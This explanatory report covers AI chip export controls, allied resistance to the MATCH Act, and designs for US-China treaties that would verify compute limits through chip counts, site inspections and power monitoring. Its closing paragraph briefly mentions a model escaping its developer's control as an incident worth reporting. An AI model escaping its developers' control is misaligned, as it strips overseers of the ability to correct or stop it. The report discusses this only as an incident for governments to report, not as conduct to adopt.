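The United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and then asked the Netherlands and Japan to follow. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Dutch government did the same for the more advanced of ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print chip patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water. The Dutch government added older immersion models in 2024 and some measuring and inspection tools in 2025. ASML has never shipped its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China.

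Both governments used national regulations in 2023 to control goods that Wassenaar does not list, although CSIS writes that neither can do so. EU law lets a member state add its own controls for public security reasons. CSIS's claim that both governments prefer to act multilaterally and without publicity, to avoid Chinese retaliation, is better supported.

The Dutch and Japanese rules leave gaps that matter to China's chipmakers. They require licenses rather than banning sales outright, and Chinese factories that make older kinds of chip can still get many machines. SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors on DUV machines, which need spare parts, software and visits from engineers for years after delivery. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says that allied firms have sold Chinese companies tools and servicing that American firms may not, and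 that Chinese companies use subsidiaries and fronts to get around rules aimed at particular companies.

### The Match Act

The Match Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would give allies a deadline to close these gaps. The original bill would ban sales to China of "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot make itself, including at least immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep, narrow holes into cooled wafers. It would also cut off equipment, servicing and technical support for every factory run by Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies. Lawmakers have since dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce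 of chip export discretion*.

In June Baumgartner (2026), a Republican congressman, proposed a more detailed version for the House defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The Commerce and State Departments would have 90 days to list the chokepoint equipment and the Chinese factories that warrant controls. They would start talks with allies immediately. After 240 days, or 300 with a one-time extension, they would have to certify that every supplier country had adopted matching controls or name those that had not.

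The United States would then claim jurisdiction over the equipment of the countries it had named. The version removes the usual allowance for small amounts of American content, so a single controlled American part could bring a Dutch machine under US law. It also suggests restricting American components that allied toolmakers depend on, such as light sources. Commerce could lift the controls for a country that adopted its own, but would have to restore them if that country weakened its rules. The section would expire after five years.

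The proposed countrywide ban would not cover existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run, such as those of Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC. This exclusion should make the proposal easier for South Korea and Taiwan to accept.

A long deadline gives diplomats more time to negotiate, but it also lets Chinese factories stockpile equipment. ASML's revenue was about €32.7 billion in 2025, and CSIS puts China's share at 27%. At that rate, ASML would take in about €7 billion from China in 300 days, though not all of it from equipment the act would cover.

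The Business Times reports that the House's final version of the pending defense bill includes the Match Act too. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8, and as of December 9 Congress was on course to pass it within days. News reports in late November still gave the allies' deadline as 150 days.

The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill for months. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on November 26 that the bill went "way too far," according to Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. He said the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if Congress passed it. He also planned to raise the matter with other EU trade ministers, and ten Dutch lawmakers wanted the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's foreign reach, according to Xinhua's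 *Roundup* (2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris a week later. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, standing beside him, said Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure (Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense*).

The Netherlands objects to the United States deciding its export rules, as well as to losing sales. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson said that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Netherlands has tightened its controls several times under American pressure, so it might well accept some of the restrictions the United States wants if it could adopt them as its own.

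### What each partner stands to lose

Chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second-largest and the United States' third-largest, according to Chris McGuire, who supports the Match Act. All three countries would lose sales, but the Netherlands would lose the most relative to its size. American toolmakers have already lost much of this business, so they gain if their foreign competitors lose it too.

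| Partner | What Washington wants | Main cost of agreeing | Main reason to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Limits on more DUV machines and their servicing | 27% to a third of ASML's revenue comes from China | ASML needs American components |
| Japan | The same for its toolmakers | Sales to China, and a risk to mineral supplies | It depends on the United States for defense |
| South Korea | Limits on memory and equipment for China | Samsung and SK hynix have large factories there | Controls hold back Chinese memory makers |
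| Malaysia | Checks on reexports and Chinese tenants | Rent and investment from Chinese customers | Its data centers need American chips |
| UAE | Secure data centers and less Chinese equipment | Chinese suppliers and partners | Access to Nvidia's best chips |

China can raise the economic cost to allies of enforcing these rules. CSIS says the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands, partly because of American pressure over the short-lived 2025 rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the chip shortages that followed shut down Honda plants in Mexico. China also restricted exports of rare earths in autumn 2025. Tan notes that China controls 93% of the world's production of magnets, which weapons and cars need.

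CSIS adds that cutting off CXMT and YMTC would worsen a memory shortage that had already pushed prices up by about 90% in early 2026. That would also hurt American AI companies, whose own demand causes part of the shortage.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. They probably would try harder, but China's lithography industry meets only about 1% of the country's needs, according to CSIS, and Beijing has already been telling chip factories since December 2025 to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers.

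### How allies took being ranked

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put ten EU member states in its top tier and 17, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, in its middle tier. The European Commission said the same day that it was concerned, and argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's interest. Polish ministers objected to their country's tier because Poland is a NATO member that spends heavily on American weapons.

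The ranking also clashed with the EU's single market, in which goods normally move freely. A German company could have bought H100s with few restrictions but might have needed American permission to send them to a data center in Warsaw.

A government ranked below its neighbors has less reason to spend money enforcing American rules, particularly if cooperating can't raise its rank. When the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it removed a source of resentment but also the rule's main reward for cooperation, the doubled chip allocation.

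### Permits and prosecutions in Southeast Asia

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, transship or send through the country any high-performance AI chip of American origin. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The government relied on a general clause of its 2010 Strategic Trade Act while it considered adding the chips to its regular control list. Thailand's comparable 2019 law lets officials require permits for goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The American controls have a broader purpose, which also covers ordinary military use and surveillance.

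Permits help only if customs officers can recognize a server that an exporter has mislabeled. A smuggler who lies to American suppliers will probably lie to Malaysian customs too. But the permit requirement makes shipping without a permit a crime in Malaysia, so local police can investigate without relying on American law.

Malaysia's permit rule applies only to chips that leave the country, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents them in a Malaysian data center. Malaysia also has good reasons to want such customers. Tan cites forecasts that Southeast Asia's data center market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and that the region's market for leasing space and power to other companies' servers will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's. But American cloud companies are investing over $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, so these countries also have a lot to lose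 by angering Washington.

Singapore's role in the chip trade is mainly in billing rather than shipping. Customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for roughly a fifth of Nvidia's sales in early 2025, but the government said that goods physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Singapore's police may therefore have company records for a shipment that never passed through the port.

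In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The government valued the servers at $390 million. Singapore says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it does not tolerate companies that use deception to evade them. Fraud charges are consistent with that position, but they would not apply to a seller who disclosed where the servers were going.

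Cooperation also depends on what the United States gives in return. In September 2025 Singapore asked American authorities for help with its inquiry into Megaspeed. Singapore says it received "limited information or assistance," according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). American prosecutors may have wanted to protect their own case. If Singapore's account is right, though, the United States missed a chance to work with the government best placed to seize records and question staff.

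### What Washington offers in return

The Gulf agreements come closest to an exchange of chips for security. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, with American companies running much of its capacity. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42.

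The United States has approved exports more slowly than the reported plan envisaged. G42's license of November 2025 covers 35,000 Blackwell chips, about a third of its annual share under that plan. Both G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain must meet security and reporting requirements that BIS oversees. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested in it in 2024.

Chip deliveries to the Gulf are hard to track, and there seems to be no public total. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s and licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400. That is about 6,800 H100s installed and 19,000 more licensed. All were for Microsoft's own data centers, where an American company controls access.

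These agreements give Washington leverage because it can withhold the next license if a buyer breaks the conditions. That leverage is greatest while a data center campus is only partly built. But the United States has reasons to keep approving licenses, including Gulf investment in American data centers and its wish to keep Huawei out of the Gulf.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is meant to work in many more countries. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data center equipment, models and applications, and the government supports the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The packages still need export licenses. A package run by an American company may be easier to monitor than servers sold through resellers, but the program's purpose is to increase sales. CSIS sees a conflict between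 this strategy and new restrictions on allies, since a country that fears sudden American rules has a reason not to depend on American technology.

The United States launched Pax Silica, the diplomatic side of the same effort, in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands and Taiwan were not among them.

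By August 2026 the Pax Silica declaration had 25 signatories. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new signatories at the time of a June summit, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten. Thirty-five countries signed a separate statement on access to AI, and that figure is sometimes confused with the declaration's membership. MLex describes the statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation.

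Pax Silica has so far required little of its members. In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration that treats protecting AI supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The working groups could eventually produce common rules without Russia's participation. For now, Pax Silica has even less to enforce than Wassenaar, which has a control list.

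### The profit in holding out

Every government that turns away Chinese customers leaves more business for the governments that don't. In simplified form, a state gains by hosting this trade if:

benefit from the trade > chance of punishment × cost of punishment

Suppose Chinese tenants are worth $100 million a year to a country, and losing access to American chips would cost it $2 billion. Hosting them pays if the chance of punishment is below 5%. If neighboring countries then expel their Chinese tenants and the displaced demand doubles the benefit to $200 million, that threshold rises to 10%. A growing coalition therefore makes staying outside more tempting, unless the United States also gets better at detecting and punishing the holdouts.

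This problem is much smaller for lithography. ASML and Japan's Nikon are the only important makers of immersion machines, so the Dutch and Japanese governments can close the market together, and each can easily see whether the other country is selling. The Dutch would have little reason to stop if Nikon could take the orders. But dozens of countries could host a data center, and its tenants can hide behind a shell company. The Match Act therefore has a better chance of producing common rules than any agreement among countries that host data centers.

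When an allied government refuses to enforce the same rules, the United States can sometimes use its own law to control that country's companies. This works best on a company that needs an American part it can't replace and has assets or customers in the United States. ASML meets both conditions, because it makes light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego. Since December 2024 the United States has claimed authority over some foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. It could end that exemption without asking either country. Sjoerdsma's plan to ask Washington not to enforce the Match Act suggests he expects ASML would have to obey it.

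But a government can order its companies to disobey American rules. In June 1982 the Reagan administration banned European subsidiaries and licensees of American firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told companies to honor their contracts, and the administration lifted the ban in November. A 1996 EU law also forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and the EU could try to extend it to the Match Act. If it succeeded, ASML would have to break either American or EU law.

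American law is also a poor substitute for local police. BIS can stop Nvidia from supplying a Malaysian data center, but it can't search the building, compel the staff to answer questions or arrest the owner without Malaysia's help. Two of the four men charged in the Supermicro case are fugitives. A company that switched to Huawei's chips would escape most of the threat. BIS has warned against using those chips, but it would have trouble enforcing the warning in a country whose government disagreed with it.

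## Could China and the United States join one regime?

A regime that included both China and the United States would limit the governments that wrote it, and each would need its own way to check that the other was complying. But it could cover the models that companies in either country train at home, as well as the chips China makes for itself.

### Three designs

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The United States, China and any other country that manufactures advanced chips would negotiate the founding agreement. Operators of large computing systems would report how much AI computation they do to a national authority and to the new agency. Later, the hardware itself would report to the agency.

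The agency and its members would agree on limits, which would become law in each member country, so a company that broke them would answer to its own government. The agency could also lower the limits as algorithms improved. This would give it more power than the IAEA, which checks promises that states have already made. Prosecution is the weak point, because if Beijing or Washington decided to protect a company, the agency could do little except tell the other members.

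Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Inspectors measure nuclear material by weight. If the IAEA's board finds a state in breach, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. An AI version would give states access to chips if they accepted inspections. Aguirre's proposal includes a similar exchange, with technical support for members and export controls on advanced hardware for everyone else.

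This bargain suits Malaysia or Brazil better than it suits China or the United States. The treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union and later China keep their weapons, and any of them could veto Security Council action against itself. The treaties Washington and Moscow signed with each other are better precedents. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each destroyed a whole class of missiles and kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The main penalty for cheating was that the other side could stop complying, as the United States did in 2019 after accusing Russia of a violation.

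The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, has proposed a much stricter design. It expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites.

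Penalties would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could go as far as disrupting a country's AI projects, even if it had never joined the regime.

These limits are far below current practice. Training Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 24 times as many operations as the ban would allow. The now-removed US license requirement for model weights started at 100 times the ban's threshold. Companies could keep using the models they already had. The table shows how long a group of H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take to reach each threshold.

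| Number of H100s | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Training a model large enough to break the ban would take five years on 16 chips, but the computation needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could produce a model as capable as one trained today with 10^24 operations in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research into better training methods, and would enforce this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

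The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce. A better algorithm can start as an idea in one person's head, and it is hard to imagine either China or the United States letting the other's officials question its best computer scientists.

### Declaring sites and counting chips

To begin verification, each government would give the other a list of its data centers to check against satellite images, electricity use and its own intelligence. Public records would be a poor substitute for these lists. Richardson and colleagues found no identifiable operator for 53% of the data center projects they studied, and they warn that some governments deliberately underreport and that the data has gaps, especially for projects in China.

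This step works today for large sites, because a data center like Huawei's at Horinger, whose computing equipment needs 170 megawatts, is difficult to hide from a satellite. But a thousand H100s need only about 1.3 megawatts, which wouldn't stand out in an ordinary factory, and someone could use them to break the 10^24 ban every month.

The next step is to count the chips, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium:

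missing chips = opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported or retired − chips found

New chips are easier to count because few factories make them. China would have to admit inspectors to SMIC's production lines, and probably to the companies that supply Huawei's memory and packaging. No such arrangement exists, though the methods would be familiar from other industries.

It would be hard to verify how many chips China already has when an agreement begins. Estimates of how many have been smuggled in are so uncertain that the United States couldn't tell an honest Chinese declaration from one that left out a million H100-equivalents, and the Chinese government may not know the true number either. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and think this suspicion could undermine the whole agreement. They propose searching for hidden chips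 by combining sales records, police work, intelligence, power monitoring and short-notice inspections.

Registering only new chips and letting the old ones become obsolete might be easier, but whether it would work depends on the regime's aim. If the aim is only to keep either country from secretly overtaking the other, the hidden chips' share of the world's computing power matters more than their number. The world's stock of computing power more than doubles every year, so a hidden stock would lose most of its importance within a few years. For a ban on large training runs, however, Scher and colleagues are right that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, because a thousand hidden H100s are enough to break the ban however many chips there are elsewhere.

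### Inspecting sites and checking what the chips did

Inspectors can already count a data center's chips and test a random sample, and location checks could help between visits. The difficulty is deciding whom to let in. The strictest security plans for AI companies aim to keep foreign intelligence services away from model weights, but a rival state's inspection team would almost certainly include people who report to such a service.

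Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. Neutral inspectors and rules that let visitors see serial numbers but not screens would reduce the risk. Military data centers are a worse problem, because neither government will want to open them and an exemption would give both an obvious place to cheat.

Even a perfect count of the chips doesn't show what they computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification. Some are built into the chip, some use separate equipment and some rely on people. The paper examines methods including network taps, analog sensors, rerunning part of the computation, and whistleblower programs.

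A network tap measures traffic between groups of chips. Training needs far more of this traffic than running a finished model does, so an inspector could spot a big training run without reading the data. The two are getting harder to tell apart, though, because a model that learns by trial and error spends much of its training time generating answers, which looks like ordinary use.

Rerunning part of the training gives stronger evidence. The operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, so that it can't alter them later without being detected. The inspectors pick a few intervals at random and repeat the training on chips they trust, using the declared data and code. If the results match, the operator was telling the truth about those intervals. If it lied about 10% of all intervals, checking 29 would give a 95%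 chance of catching at least one lie.

But chips don't always produce the same result twice, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. They would also need a secure place to run the check, because it requires the model's weights and training data. Even if the results matched, inspectors would learn nothing about work the operator never declared.

A power meter can help inspectors check for undeclared work, because its readings indicate the most computation a site could have done. Suppose inspectors can account for 90% of the work at a site with 10,000 H100s. The remaining 10% equals the full output of 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 operations in a month. Reaching 10^26 would take eight years. Inspectors can therefore verify a high limit with fairly crude methods, but a limit as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose would require near-perfect accounting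 at thousands of sites.

Power meters, network monitoring, site visits and interviews use existing equipment and skills, although no government has used them to enforce an AI treaty. Chips could also remotely send proof of what work they are doing, but Scher and colleagues describe such methods as being at an early stage and would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

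### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

The nuclear comparison works best for production. Enriching uranium takes large, specialized plants, and making advanced chips takes even rarer factories. In some ways chips are easier to manage than nuclear material. They carry serial numbers, many have a built-in way to verify their identity, and they become outdated within years, while plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

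The comparison with nuclear safeguards starts to fail on measurement. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure changes little because it depends on physics. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model is uncertain and falls every year. An AI treaty would have to keep lowering its limits to stay equally strict, and a government that had accepted the original limit might refuse a lower one.

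Nuclear inspectors also have more time than chip inspectors would. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within a month. A site with 10,000 H100s could break the 10^24 ban in three days. If a government openly quit the treaty, a site with 100,000 could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. By contrast, the negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal tried to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a weapon. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They say scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning time to a decade or more, but they chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI.

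Civilian use makes AI chips harder to control than nuclear material. Most power reactors run on uranium that a country would have to enrich much further before it could build a bomb. Data center chips need no such conversion, and the same ones can run models for customers during the day and train a new model at night. Most of them belong to private companies, which would object to leaving hardware idle and admitting foreign inspectors more than state nuclear laboratories may.

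Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can take it back, but if they find that a company has trained a forbidden model, they can close the site and copies of the weights may already be elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 chips, which are enough to run a model with a trillion weights. They recognize that a treaty of this kind therefore has to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

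The nuclear system has sometimes failed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. An AI regime with a similar record would slow the spread of dangerous models considerably, but that might not satisfy people who think a single violation could cause human extinction.

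### What the two governments have agreed

China and the United States have set up talks about AI, but neither has accepted any limit on its chips or training. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they established a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy write in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

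The two governments used different terms for AI in describing their dialogue. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term, but China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference is small, but a treaty would depend on shared definitions.

The incident channel has a precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and nine years before their first agreement to limit nuclear arms. The new channel is much less defined. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, public statements still did not explain who would staff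 the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that analysts still saw value in the summit's working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, but neither government has published a text. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

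China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention that agreement. It says only that Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. A longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports that Trump listed superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. A promise about military decisions would be hard to verify in any case, because an inspector can't tell from a weapon or a data center whether an officer really considered the machine's advice.

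At the same gathering, Trump opposed global AI regulation, warning that it could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). His position seems to rule out an agency like the one Aguirre proposes, at least while he is president, but it leaves room for a narrow agreement between the two countries.

### China's proposed world body

China has been more willing than the United States to propose institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi repeated the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. China's July action plan emphasized shared infrastructure, common standards and help for developing countries, but it did not cap training or give anyone the right to inspect Chinese data centers.

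At the following year's Shanghai AI conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). An organization built on such partnerships could appeal to governments that resent American rankings and licenses. But it would mainly spread access to AI, whereas the designs from Aguirre and from Scher and colleagues would restrict the most powerful AI. The world body China has proposed so far has no hard limits, and the United States has rejected the idea of a world body while keeping its own hard limits.

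### Containment or a lead worth keeping?

Beijing regards American chip controls as part of a wider effort to hold China back. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment." At the White House in September 2026, he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other," according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). China's government has said the chip bills now before Congress would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order."

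US officials answer that the controls are about weapons and surveillance. But the rules list no steps China could take to have the controls lifted, which makes the Chinese interpretation easier to believe. A treaty could specify such steps, but it would also need strict export controls on countries outside it, so China would have to help enforce the kind of rule it now condemns.

China also has a more tactical reason to talk. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), written after the leaders' May summit, says Beijing wants to prevent new tariffs and export controls. The talks haven't done so yet. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the rule took effect on the day the two presidents met.

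Officials in Washington worry that a deal would give away an advantage. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said in September that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls," according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The White House replied that its export controls were the most rigorous in modern history. Bessent also doesn't want to trade away the American lead, which he calls the best defense against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

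Scher and colleagues acknowledge that losing the American lead is a drawback of their plan. They think the plan is worthwhile anyway, partly because the lead is short. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely than they do, or who expects a lead of a few months to decide a war, could reasonably reject that trade-off.

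The two countries would also have to agree on how much computing power each could have. The United States has about eight times as much AI computing power on its territory as China. A freeze at current levels would preserve that ratio, which China would probably reject. Equal totals would require deep American cuts or years of Chinese growth. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan accepted the ratio, came to resent it and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 1934.

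A cap on each training run avoids this argument, because it applies equally to both countries and lets the United States keep its larger stock of chips for serving customers. It would still erode the American lead in model quality, since Chinese companies could catch up while American companies were held at the cap.

Neither government is close to accepting such a cap. Scher and colleagues suggest working toward one in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could start by defining which events to report through the incident channel. Stolen weights and a model that escapes its developer's control would be obvious candidates, and requiring reports within a day or two wouldn't force either country to reveal any of its chips.
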